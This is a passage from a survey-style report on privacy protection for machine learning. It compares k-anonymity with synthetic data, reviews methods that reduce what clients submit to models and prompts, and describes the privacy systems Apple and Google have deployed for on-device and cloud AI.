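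Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*. They drew samples of 1,000 patients from the Texas hospital records that Stadler and colleagues had used, and trained models to predict each patient's risk of dying. Their Bayesian network beat k-anonymity at every k. The table shows both groups' results, from logistic regression for the census and student data and from a random forest for the hospital data.

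| Training data | Census income | Student grades | Hospital death risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.6% | 71.9% | – |
| k = 3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | – |
| k = 5 | – | – | 68% |
| k = 10 | 84.2% | 82.6% | 65% |
| k = 20 | – | – | 64% |
| k = 27 | 83.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Synthetic, from a Bayesian network | 82.8% | 75.6% | 72% |

The choice of k affects the size of the gap but can't explain the disagreement, since the two ranges overlap. In the hospital data, raising k from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by four points, to about what a model would achieve by always giving the most common answer. The census models lost only about one point between k = 3 and k = 27.

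The results more likely differ because the two groups reached k in different ways. ARX can coarsen a value until enough records share it, and de Reus and colleagues allowed it to suppress at most 20% of records. The procedure that Sarmin and colleagues tested deletes every record whose combination of values occurs fewer than k times. With only 1,000 records to start from, this soon leaves the model short of examples. The type of data does not fully explain the difference either, because Sarmin and colleagues also used the census data, and there too the Bayesian network offered a better balance of privacy and usefulness once k reached 10.

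ARX suppressed between 74% and 84% of the cells in the student table, yet accuracy rose by 11 to 17 percentage points. De Reus and colleagues suspect that the suppression had the effect of selecting useful columns. They don't state whether the test records had also gone through ARX. If they had, the scores would partly reflect how easy the altered records were to predict, and real students' records may be easier or harder.

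The choice of generator matters more than the choice between the two methods. Among the generators, only the Bayesian network reached 72%. On the same hospital data, the diffusion model TabDDPM reached 63%, PATE-GAN between 51% and 63%, and PrivBayes between 23% and 66%, depending on ε. If Sarmin and colleagues had tested only TabDDPM, k-anonymity would have outperformed synthetic data at every k.

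*k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021) compared four k-anonymization algorithms on four datasets. Accuracy generally fell as k rose, by an amount that depended strongly on the dataset and the algorithm. On some datasets the loss remained acceptable even at k = 100.

### A dispute over the same hospital records

Sarmin and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to Stadler and colleagues, who had concluded that synthetic data offer no better balance of privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymization. In the earlier experiments, models trained on generalized data were more accurate than models trained on synthetic data from a Bayesian network. Sarmin and colleagues found the opposite with the same hospital data, prediction task and type of generator.

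Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before k-anonymization but not before synthesis. Sarmin and colleagues capped them for both methods, which is fairer because a hospital can also cap extreme bills before synthesis.

Their second objection is that the attacker in the original game only had to notice that an outlier was present, because the tables made without the target usually contained no other outlier. Sarmin and colleagues put a different outlier into the tables made without the target. The attacker then could not reliably identify any of the five targets from synthetic data, even when its accusations had to be right only 60% of the time. With k-anonymity, it still identified two to four of them, depending on k. But the researchers did not retrain the attacker on tables with other outliers, and a retrained one might do better.

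They also use this objection to explain why PrivBayes and PATE-GAN had appeared to violate differential privacy, arguing that the tables with and without the target came from different distributions. That explanation fails because the differential privacy guarantee holds for every person's record, even an extreme outlier's.

Their own privacy figures raise a similar problem. In another test, they attacked the models trained on the protected data and reported an attacker's advantage of 0.75 for PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee allows at most about 0.105. Either the software did not meet its guarantee or the attack detected something other than membership. Either way, these scores are weak evidence that one method is more private than another.

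### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Comparison of Three Anonymization Tools for a Health Fitness Study*, Francis, Jurak and colleagues (2025) asked whether scientists would have reached the same conclusions from protected data. The original study covered 713 Slovenian schoolchildren. It recommended that children whose parents drove them to school from nearby be encouraged to walk or cycle.

The researchers compared ARX at k = 2, the generator CTGAN, and SynDiffix, which builds synthetic tables by grouping similar records, suppressing rare ones and adding noise. They checked 16 statements from the study against each tool's output. CTGAN's output contradicted 11 of them, including the main recommendation, and its average distance to school was 7.5 kilometres instead of 3.3. The ARX and SynDiffix outputs supported the recommendation and contradicted none of the statements, though each left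 several undecided.

CTGAN had the lowest risk of attribute inference, at most 0.03, compared with 0.04 for SynDiffix and 0.14 for ARX. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 100 held-back children, and the interval for one ARX score runs from 0 to 0.34. Francis and colleagues regard any score below 0.5 as strong anonymity, a much looser standard than the limit of 0.1 that Johann and colleagues cite.

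They also compared how much work each tool required. ARX needed about 200 lines of code and expert decisions about how to group values, while CTGAN needed five lines and SynDiffix two. But SynDiffix shifts some of the work to analysts, who have to extract a separate table for each analysis. Prasser, a developer of ARX, and Francis, a developer of SynDiffix, prepared the data for their own tools, while CTGAN ran with its default settings. However, the researchers report that MOSTLY AI's commercial product did no better than CTGAN on these records.

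In *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility* (2025), Pau, Bachot and colleagues gave the records of 315 French breast cancer patients to four providers and repeated 76 statistical analyses on the dataset each one returned.

| Method | Similar results | Reduction in singling-out measure | Reduction in inference measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 79% | 53% | 25% |
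| Self-service tool with simple changes to each column | 78% | 41% | 30% |
| "Avatars", each generated from a patient's nearest neighbours | 63% | 59% | 40% |
| Autoregressive generator | 22% | 65% | 5% |

The autoregressive generator spread cancer drugs almost evenly across the patients. In the real data, all 305 patients with a recorded follow-up treatment had received trastuzumab, but in the synthetic data only 25 had. The same generator had the best score for singling out, but this score measured only the share of categories containing a single patient, so inaccurate data can score well on it. The self-service tool left 37% of the variables unchanged, which helps explain its accurate results.

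Tailoring the protection to a planned analysis seems to help. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* (2026), an analysis of diagnoses and hospital stays, cites earlier work on kidney patients in which settings chosen for a particular use reproduced results better than generic ones. The targeted version also did better in the drug-safety study.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, check whether one release dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither version dominates in Halilovic and colleagues' results, because the targeted version protects better against singling out and membership inference, while the synthetic version protects better against attribute inference and keeps more records. Averaging the scores would produce a winner, but Thees and colleagues show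 that the winner can change depending on how the analyst scales each measure.

### What the rankings leave open for a live service

All these researchers compared releases. Most also used records from outside the release, but not to test a new client's privacy.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Use of records from outside the release |
|---|---|---|
| Halilovic and colleagues | Hazard ratios, similarity, attacks | Baseline for attacks |
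| Johann and colleagues | Risk scores, similarity, attacks | Baseline for attacks |
| De Reus and colleagues | Accuracy, energy use | Accuracy test, form of records not stated |
| Sarmin and colleagues | Accuracy, similarity, membership inference | Accuracy test on 5,000 real records, non-members in attacks |
| Francis and colleagues | Scientific conclusions, effort, attribute inference | Baseline for attacks |
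| Pau and colleagues | Statistical results, rare categories | None |

The part of the hospital experiment closest to deployment used 5,000 real records to stand in for new patients. The model received their values with no coarsening except caps on extreme numbers. The experiment shows how accurate the model was on these records, but nobody measured what an intruder could learn from them.

Anonymeter excludes this risk by design. In the drug-safety data, its attack correctly inferred high blood pressure for 92.6% of the patients outside the release, and its formula subtracts that success rate as a baseline. The subtraction makes sense for judging a release, because the release did not disclose those patients' records.

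The detail a model needs from new patients can depend on how its training data were made k-anonymous. Sarmin and colleagues tested a procedure that reaches k by deleting records, so the remaining ages can stay exact. A model trained on those records would need a new patient's exact age, just like one trained on the synthetic data. Halilovic and colleagues grouped ages into bands of five or ten years and stored the midpoint of each, so a service could accept a band instead of an exact age.

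A change that lowers a release's score can benefit new clients. The generalized breast cancer data lost points because the provider had removed the date of birth, so analysts could not calculate ages. The broad version of the insurance data did worst at reproducing the drug-safety study, and it was missing ten entire columns about patients' illnesses and treatments. A model trained on either dataset might predict less well, but new patients would not need to submit the missing information to use it.

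## Experiments on reducing what new clients submit

If a service asks new clients for less, an intruder has less to find, whatever the organization did with its training data. Between 2020 and 2023, three research groups tested how much a service can leave out before its predictions become less accurate. Goldsteen and colleagues replaced exact inputs with broader categories in models that were already trained. Staab and colleagues chose the categories before collecting the training data. Tran and Fioretto let each client stop answering once the result was certain.

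### Bands from an existing model

Goldsteen and colleagues designed their method in 2020 for organizations that want to keep their existing model. The organization runs a set of exact records through the model, then trains a decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions by splitting the records on one feature at a time.

Suppose the tree for a hospital's risk model first splits patients at age 40, then splits the younger patients at age 25 and the older ones at a blood pressure of 140. The method uses all these thresholds to define three age bands (under 25, 25–39, and 40 or over) and two blood pressure bands. Every patient fills in an age band and a blood pressure band, even though the tree never uses blood pressure for patients under 40.

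The software then tests the original model on coarsened records. In place of each coarse record, it gives the model a typical real record from the same branch of the tree. It measures relative accuracy, which is the share of the model's original predictions that stay the same. If this share is higher than the organization requires, the software cuts off the lowest level of the tree, which merges some bands, and tests again. If the share is too low, the software restores exact values for the feature whose bands hide the least information relative to the accuracy lost by using them.

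One of the four test datasets came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US residents. A neural network predicted how happy the respondents were in their marriages.

| Feature | All predictions unchanged | Up to 2% of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Not needed | Not needed |
| General happiness | "Very happy" or any other answer | "Very happy" or any other answer |
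| Race | Exact | "White" or any other answer |
| Work status | Exact | Five groups |
| Age | Exact | 54 bands |
| Number of children | Exact | Exact |
| Answer about X-rated films | Exact | Exact |
| Disclosure risk | 0.771 | 0.047 |

To calculate the disclosure risk, Goldsteen and colleagues gave each record a score of one divided by the number of records with the same values, and averaged the scores. A unique record scores 1, and one of 20 identical records scores 0.05. The exact data had a risk of 0.788, so the bands that changed no predictions barely reduced it. Even marital status was easy to drop, because the researchers had already removed everyone who gave no answer about marital happiness, so nearly all the remaining respondents were presumably married.

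The drop to 0.047 is much larger but hard to interpret. The formula divides the number of distinct combinations by the number of records. The paper counts 222 distinct records among 2,446, which would give a risk of 0.091, not 0.047. The count also seems low, since the bands for age, race, work status and happiness alone allow 1,080 combinations. The 222 may be the typical records that the software passed to the model. In that case, someone who stole the clients' forms would see more distinct combinations than the score reflects.

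### A score based on the width of the bands

While choosing the bands, the software does not measure disclosure risk. It uses an older score for information loss, the normalized certainty penalty (NCP). For a band or group G within the full set of possible values D, the score is

$$\text{NCP}(G) = \frac{\max(G)-\min(G)}{\max(D)-\min(D)} \ \text{ for numbers,} \qquad \text{NCP}(G) = \frac{|G|}{|D|} \ \text{ for categories}$$

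An exact value scores 0 and a withheld one scores 1. If ages can run from 0 to 120, the band 30–39 scores 9/120, or 0.075. The software averages the scores over all features and records. Publishers of tables usually want a low score to preserve detail, but here the aim is a high score.

The GSS results show that this score can be a poor measure of privacy. Allowing 2% of predictions to change raised it only from 0.175 to 0.190, while the disclosure risk fell by more than 90%. Most of each score comes from dropping marital status, which adds 0.125 because it is one of eight features.

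Staab and colleagues used their four-value medical example to criticize this score. One grouping reveals who needs medication and the other does not, but both score 2/4 = 0.5 because each group contains two of the four values.

*Towards Inference-Aware Privacy Guidance for Data Preparation* (2026) proposes a measure that does distinguish them. It calculates what percentage of the records that fit what an observer can see about a person share the secret. If the four values in the medical example are equally common, the result is 100% for the revealing grouping and 50% for the other. In the paper's example, a table lists a person's medication as antiretroviral therapy. Most of the records that fit also have a diagnosis of HIV, so an observer can infer the diagnosis from the medication. The paper applies the measure to tables that an organization prepares for release, but a hospital could also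 use it to compare two versions of a form, if it first listed the secrets it wants to protect.

### Bands chosen to resist reconstruction

Staab and colleagues tested bands against attacks before choosing which to use. The organization first collects exact records from a small group of people and keeps them under strict protection. It uses these records to produce several sets of bands, attacks each set, and picks the one with the best balance of accuracy and privacy. It then puts the chosen bands on its form and uses that form to collect the large training set. New clients later fill in the same form, so an intruder who breaks in during training or deployment finds no exact values.

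The bands come from a decision tree that the researchers call the Privacy-aware Tree, or PAT. An ordinary tree looks for splits that make each group as uniform as possible in the outcome, such as whether people have a job. A common measure is the Gini impurity. If a share pᵥ of the people in group S have value v of attribute a, the impurity is

$$\text{Gini}_a(S) = \sum_v p_v(1-p_v)$$

It is zero when everyone has the same value and highest when all values are equally common. PAT looks for low impurity in the outcome y but high impurity in the set P of personal attributes. It minimizes

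$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 2\,\text{Gini}_y(S) + \alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\sigma_p\,\text{Gini}_p(S)\right)$$

The factor σₚ scales each personal attribute so that its maximum impurity is 1, and α sets the weight of privacy. Suppose that 80% of the people in a group have a job, half are women, and sex is the only personal attribute. At α = 0.7, the group scores 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.192. If 90% were women, the score would rise to 0.64, because anyone who saw a record from the group could usually guess the person's sex. PAT would therefore choose the evenly mixed group.

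Once the tree is complete, the software uses its thresholds to split each attribute into bands, as Goldsteen and colleagues did. The bands divide the records at least as finely as the tree's branches do, so the tree makes the same predictions from the coarse records as from the exact ones.

The most detailed example uses ACSEmployment, a set of 372,553 census survey records from California, to predict whether a person has a job. PAT grouped the 196 possible values of the records' 16 attributes into 34 bands. Ten attributes, including race and ancestry, had only one band each, so the form could leave them out. Everyone aged 20 to 63 was in one age band, and 24 levels of education became about five bands.

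The classifier's error rate rose by only one percentage point. An attacker who saw a coarse record got an average of 23% of the personal attributes wrong, compared with 0% for exact records. Someone who ignored the record and always guessed the most common value would be wrong 27.5% of the time, so seeing the coarse record improved the attacker's guesses by 4.5 percentage points on average. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, almost as often as with a coin toss.

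Higher accuracy reduced privacy. On this dataset, the organization could bring the error rate down to about 20% while revealing almost nothing about clients' personal attributes. Below that, each further improvement in accuracy made reconstruction much easier. PAT generally achieved the best balance between accuracy and privacy across the datasets, and it ran in seconds. The method of Goldsteen and colleagues would have taken more than a day, so the researchers limited the depth of its tree and stopped each run after two hours, which may have worsened its results.

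### Attacks on coarse records

Staab and colleagues ran eight attacks, which exposed several weaknesses. They assumed that the attacker knew the bands, since every client sees them, and had the small set of exact records.

The attacker's error rate was considerably lower on the most confident guesses, so an average error rate can hide the risk to particular people. Outside knowledge also helped the attacker. But even when the attacker knew all of a client's other attributes exactly, coarsening the remaining one made it noticeably harder to guess.

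Changing the bands between two collections increased the risk, as expected. In one test, the attacker got 47% of attributes wrong using one breach, 48% using the other, and 45% using both. Combining breaches helped the attacker in all four pairs that the researchers tested. An organization may not need to change its bands often, since bands chosen from the 2014 employment data showed no significant loss of quality on data from 2015 to 2018.

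In a linkage attack, the attacker has one list of people's occupations and another of their birthplaces, and uses the coarse records to match the entries that belong to the same person. Random matching was correct 0.24% of the time, compared with 0.25% for matching with 21 bands and 0.46% with 348 bands. The finer bands nearly doubled the attacker's success rate, but more than 99% of the matches were still wrong.

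Singling out is the most serious weakness. The researchers coarsened 223,531 employment records and looked for the rarest combination of bands.

| Privacy weight α | Total bands for 16 attributes | People with the rarest combination | Combinations this rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | about 52,000 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 19 | about 1,900 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 1 | 44 |
| 0 | 39 | 1 | 120 |
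| 0.8 | 33 | 1 | 10 |

Every attribute has at least one band, so a form with 17 bands has only one yes-or-no question. With 25 bands, one person already had a unique combination. A higher privacy weight reduced the number of people with unique combinations from 44 to 10 without changing the number of bands, but PAT has no rule that prevents them entirely.

These experiments also cannot rule out stronger attacks. When the researchers used a larger neural network to attack the bands from a rival method, the attacker's error rate fell from 39% to 30%. Larger networks did not help against PAT. The security conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that it offered no theoretical analysis of how much privacy a client is guaranteed at a given level of accuracy. Staab and colleagues replied that such a result is hard to obtain, and suggested requiring a minimum number of people in each band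 as one possible starting point.

A 2024 procedure by Anciaux and colleagues, mentioned in a 2025 survey by Staab and colleagues, addresses some of these gaps. It gives people several ways to fill in a form and guarantees k-anonymity. The procedure mainly suits decisions that follow simple rules, which often need no machine learning.

*Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) studies the network traffic of connected devices rather than survey tables. It looks for a set of features that keeps predictions accurate but makes it hard to identify anyone. A quick search first narrows the features to between 10 and 15, and then the software tests every subset of those. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, whereas the 36 features in one description of the traffic have almost 69 billion. Those 36 summary features gave better results than 2,667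 features that recorded the individual bits of the raw data.

### One question at a time

A fixed form collects the same items from every client, although many clients' results depend on only a few of them. *Personalized Privacy Auditing and Optimization at Test Time* (Tran and Fioretto, January 2023) proposed asking for one item at a time and stopping when the rest no longer affect the result. Tran and Fioretto expanded the paper in May as *Data Minimization at Inference Time*.

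They divide a client's features into public ones, which the service already has, and sensitive ones. Let R be the sensitive features that the client has revealed, with values x_R, and let U be those the client has withheld, with unknown values X_U. R is a core feature set if there is an answer ỹ such that

$$\Pr\left(f(X_U,\ X_R = x_R) = \tilde y\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

This means the model would give the same answer with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the client has withheld. When δ is zero, the answer is certain and the service does not need to ask for more data.

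In the loan example, the job score is public, and the lender approves a loan if job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income is at least zero. For the applicant with a job score of −0.9 and a location score of 1, location alone is a core feature set with δ = 0, because no income score can change the refusal.

With a small δ, the lender would not even need to ask about location, but it would wrongly refuse some applicants. It approves an applicant with this job score only if the income score exceeds the location score by at least 1.8. If both scores are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, this happens one time in 200. A lender that accepts δ = 0.01 can therefore refuse everyone with this job score without asking for anything else. The few applicants it wrongly refuses are those with very high income scores and very low location scores.

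At each step, the algorithm requests the feature whose value should leave the least uncertainty about the result. It estimates this uncertainty for each unrevealed feature, using values that are plausible given the client's earlier answers. To do this quickly, it assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. In one test on credit data, a much slower method without this assumption gave similar results.

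For a linear model such as the lender's, the service can check with certainty whether the decision is final by adding up the absolute weights of the withheld features and comparing the sum with the known part of the score. Neural networks do not allow such a simple check, so the algorithm tries sample values for the withheld features and stops if the prediction is the same for all of them. It could therefore miss a combination that would change the result.

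Tran and Fioretto tested the method on six public datasets. With neural networks and δ = 0, clients had to reveal fewer than half of their sensitive features, and on some datasets only about 10%, with little loss of accuracy. With a δ of up to 0.1, revealing 5% was enough. The largest accuracy loss they report at these settings was 0.005%.

These percentages count only the sensitive features. In the main experiments, the researchers picked between two and five features at random, treated them as sensitive and treated the rest as public. If five features are sensitive, revealing 10% of them means half a feature per client on average, so at least half of the clients revealed none, but the service already had all their other features. A new hospital patient has usually submitted nothing yet, so they may have to reveal a much larger share of their whole record.

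Tran and Fioretto left a reliable check for non-linear models as an open problem, and work on explaining neural networks may help to solve it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) searches for a small set of features that is enough to determine a network's prediction, using software that proves whether changes to the other features could alter the result. If time runs out, it returns the smallest set it has found. The examples are pictures of traffic signs, and the search starts from a complete picture. A service that has only some of a client's answers could use the same kind of proof to decide whether to stop asking questions, but it would still need a way to choose which questions to ask.

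### What the questions reveal

The lender learns nothing new from the order of the questions. The algorithm uses only the earlier answers to choose each question and to decide when to stop, so anyone who has those answers could work out the order. They could also work out the final decision.

Someone who can see only which fields an applicant filled in may still learn something about the answers. If the lender always asks for location before income, a form without an income shows that job and location were enough to decide. This narrows the possible values of both, even if the answers are encrypted.

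If the applicant's phone, which has every value, picks the smallest sufficient set, the choice itself can reveal something about the withheld values. Suppose an applicant has a job score of −0.4, and either a location score above 0.2 or an income score below −0.2 is then enough for a refusal. The phone submits only the location if that is sufficient, and otherwise tries the income. If it submits only the income, the lender can conclude that the location score is 0.2 or less.

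Withheld features may also be easy to guess from the revealed ones. If job and income scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, learning the job score reduces the standard deviation of the income score by 40%. The lender already has estimates like this because the algorithm uses them to choose its questions. Counts of revealed features don't account for this kind of inference, which is why Staab and colleagues call them naive in their 2025 survey.

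The method also requires exact values where a range would be enough. The applicant with a job score of −0.9 does not have to reveal a location score of exactly 1, because the lender can refuse the loan once it knows that the location score is above −0.8. The survey suggests research on methods for choosing both which feature to request and how much detail, with the option of requesting more later if necessary.

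### Exact records that are still necessary

All three methods use some people's exact records to reduce what others have to submit. Goldsteen and colleagues start from a trained model and need a set of full records to build and test the bands. Tran and Fioretto also start from a trained model and calculate averages and correlations from the training data, which they assume to be public.

Staab and colleagues found that bands chosen from 5% of the training records were almost as good as bands chosen from all of them. In the employment data, 5% is still about 11,000 people. The researchers argue that an organization can protect such a sample more easily than a running service, for example by having outsiders check that it deletes the data. But the people in the sample still have to trust the organization with their exact values.

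Synthetic records could replace real ones in choosing the bands or estimating the correlations, but none of the three groups tested this. The organization would still have to collect exact records to train the generator.

### Messages to language models

The methods described so far need data with fixed columns, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice writes free text, which may mention an illness in one sentence and an employer in another. Researchers have recently studied how much of this information a language model needs.

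*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a search for the least revealing version of a message that still gets a good answer. The software first marks personal details such as names, places and occupations. It can keep each detail, replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York, or replace it with a placeholder. The search starts with the most private version and restores a little detail at each step until the answer is good enough. The software puts the original details back into the answer, and another language model compares the result with the answer to the full message.

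The table gives the results for everyday requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations.

| Model that answers | Details deleted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The larger models did not need most of the details. The smallest model needed the most details, but it can run on the user's own device, so the message can stay under the user's control.

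The search does not protect anyone, because it sends the full message to the model to get an answer for comparison. A practical tool would have to predict which details are necessary before sending anything. The nine models did poorly when Zhou and colleagues asked them to make this prediction. They often made a detail vaguer when the software could have deleted it, and so revealed more than necessary.

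The researchers asked two other language models to guess the original details from the remaining text. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of the deleted details and between 5.6% and 14.9% of those made vaguer. The models were from 2024, so current ones might recover more.

Whether deleting personal information harms the answer depends on the request. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 messages with five personal statements each and removed one statement at a time. A reward model, a program trained to rate answers, scored the results. For requests to carry out a task, removing information about the user's relationships lowered the score by an average of 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19 points.

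Replacing a detail with an invented one can be worse than deleting it. When a task request contained health information, deleting it scored 14.04 points higher than replacing it, because the model based its answer on the false detail. In personal conversations, replacing it scored slightly higher, since the model could still respond sympathetically to an invented illness.

These losses do not necessarily contradict the high deletion rates that Zhou and colleagues found. Many of the details in their study were names and addresses, which software can put back into the answer afterwards. Liu and colleagues removed whole statements about people's circumstances, and those circumstances may determine what a good answer is.

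They also found that one statement often repeats part of another. If a user mentions being a student, this implies that they study, so deleting only the sentence about studying doesn't hide that fact. To handle such cases, they trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to run on the user's device. It finds the sensitive statements, handles each one according to the request, and restores the details in the answer. It leaked little information and kept the answers more useful than earlier privacy tools did.

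*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls removing words "surface-level protection", because attackers can often infer the missing information from the context. It also criticizes tools that let users set a privacy level, because people interpret the levels differently and the risk depends on the whole message.

The strength of a privacy test depends on what the attacker knows. *PrivScope* (2026) covers AI agents that run partly on a user's device and send some requests to a cloud service. The attacker in its test tries to infer private values from the cleaned request alone. A real cloud service might also have the user's earlier requests, and requests that are harmless separately could reveal private information when combined. In their experiments on tables, Staab and colleagues gave some attackers this kind of additional knowledge.

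Most of these tools offer no formal guarantee. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a method meant to provide one by randomly changing individual characters before the message leaves the device. The cloud model then restores common words from context, while rare strings, such as an unusual surname or an account number, should remain hard to reconstruct. Earlier methods added noise to whole words or sentences and often made the text incoherent.

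But sensitive words can be common too. A model that can repair a misspelled "hospital" can probably also repair "diabetes", and the diagnosis may be what the user most wants to hide. The formal protection also weakens as the text gets longer, because the privacy losses of the characters add up. If ε is 0.5 for one character, it is 5 for two ten-letter surnames that differ in every letter, which is too high to reliably hide which one the user typed.

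## What deployed systems show

Apple and Google both use synthetic data to improve the language models on their phones and servers, and both have built separate systems to protect what people submit to those models. According to the companies' descriptions, synthetic data plays no part in protecting these live requests. These two companies don't represent every organization, and they have unusual resources because they control the phones, the operating systems and some of the chips. A hospital that relies on a cloud provider could not easily build similar systems.

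### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple's models need examples that resemble real emails to write and summarize email well. Apple explained in 2025 how it obtains such examples without collecting anyone's messages. A language model first writes a large set of artificial messages on many topics, including an invitation to play tennis the next day. Apple turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as the message's language, topic and length. It then sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.

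Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds which of Apple's synthetic messages is closest to them. It adds random noise when it reports the result, so Apple can learn which messages devices select often but not which one a particular device selected.

Suppose 10,000 devices choose among ten messages. Each has a 50% chance of reporting its true choice, and otherwise reports one of the ten at random. If the tennis invitation is the closest match on 2,000 devices, Apple should expect about 1,500 reports for it, compared with about 500 for a message that is the closest match on no device. Apple can use the popular messages for training or testing, or create variants for another round, such as by replacing tennis with soccer.

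These numbers are invented, and Apple's account does not give the value of ε, so readers can't calculate how strong the protection is. For a similar method that finds popular requests for custom emoji, Apple says only that hundreds of people must use a term before the method can discover it.

This arrangement protects people better than the hospital's generator does, because the real emails stay on the devices. But Apple uses the method only to improve its models, not to answer anyone's request.

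### Apple's servers for live requests

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the system that handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone. The phone sends the system the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. Apple explains that a large model in a data centre "requires unencrypted access to the user's request and accompanying personal data", so Apple restricts who can read the request and for how long. A model trained on synthetic data also has to read a new client's record, so that record stays exposed.

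The phone encrypts the request so that only a few selected servers can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The server deletes the data after returning the response. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. It generates new storage keys at every restart, so anything left on its disk becomes unreadable.

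These measures hide who sent a request but not its content. An email that mentions the user's employer and an unusual illness may still identify the user.

The two systems also protect different people. Someone who declines to share analytics contributes nothing to the synthetic emails, but their phone still sends computationally demanding requests to the servers. Apple also says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, so a request is not supposed to become a training record later.

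In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and for components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, the proof of what software is running must rest on at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in this version's full protections during a summer preview. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source version of the underlying server software so that outsiders can inspect it.

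These servers will probably receive more personal data than before. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the upgraded assistant needs deep access to data that Apple had walled off for years. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the company never stores the data.

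### Google's keyboard models

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to predict the next word and larger ones to proofread. *Synthetic and federated*, by Xu and Zhang of Google (2025), describes how synthetic data helps train both.

To train the small models, Google first prompts a large language model to write text that resembles phone messages, for example by turning an article into a conversation. This step uses no user's typing. Training the small models first on these messages instead of ordinary web text raised next-word prediction accuracy by a relative 22.8%. After further training on real typing, only a slight advantage remained. Xu and Zhang call that further training "still critical" for launching the small models, so synthetic data did not replace real records even in training.

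The training on real typing uses federated learning. Each phone adjusts a copy of the model on its own text and returns only the changes to the parameters. A server then combines the changes from many phones. Google uses the central form of differential privacy, in which the server adds the noise, so users have to trust the server. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes ε = 1 as a strong guarantee and ε = 10 as a reasonable one. A guarantee of ε = 10 is reasonable only if real attacks fall far short of what it allows.

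To create training data for proofreading, Google's Gemini model inserts typical mistakes into synthetic messages, producing pairs of incorrect and correct sentences. A small model trained on real typing, again with federated learning and differential privacy, helps estimate which examples are most typical of what phone users type, and those examples count for more in training.

None of this protects the sentence someone is typing now. For features such as next-word prediction, that sentence is protected because the model runs on the phone.

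### Google's protected cloud

Google introduced a counterpart to Apple's servers in November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) names two early uses: suggestions in Magic Cue on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries of recordings in more languages. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025), a technical brief, gives audio, end-to-end encrypted messages and screen contents as examples of what AI assistants may need to process.

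Google's design resembles Apple's. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's address, anonymous tokens replace the user's identity, and administrators cannot access the data. The system discards the data when the session ends. Slides published by USENIX (2026), a computing association, show that Google can learn how people use AI by running a language model inside secure hardware that reads the individual records and releases only aggregate statistics.

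| System | Purpose | What leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's synthetic emails | Improving models | A noisy report of the closest synthetic message |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Answering a request | The prompt and accompanying personal data, encrypted for selected servers |
| Gboard's federated learning | Improving models | Changes to the model's parameters |
| Gboard's next-word prediction | Answering a request | Nothing |
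| Google's Private AI Compute | Answering a request | The request and the personal data it needs, encrypted |

Both companies send much less data to improve a model than to answer a demanding request. Improving a model requires only patterns common to many users, while an answer has to fit one user's data.

### Running the model on the phone

If the model runs on the phone, users submit no data that anyone could intercept. They must still trust the phone's manufacturer, its operating system and any app that can read their data.

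Google itself treats the operating system as a possible weak point. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, October 2026) describes a protected area for Android phones that stores personal data in an isolated virtual machine. The virtual machine should remain secure even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. An assistant could look up and summarize someone's appointments inside this area, and only the summary would leave it. The language model does not run there yet, but this is planned.

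The main drawback of local computation is limited capability. Apple and Google built their cloud systems because some tasks require larger models than a phone can run. But phones can handle a growing range of tasks locally. In *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, Bonggolto (2026) describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 model that runs on the Pixel's own chip and can help plan trips and suggest recipes without an internet connection. Bonggolto also reports faster responses.

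### Secure hardware

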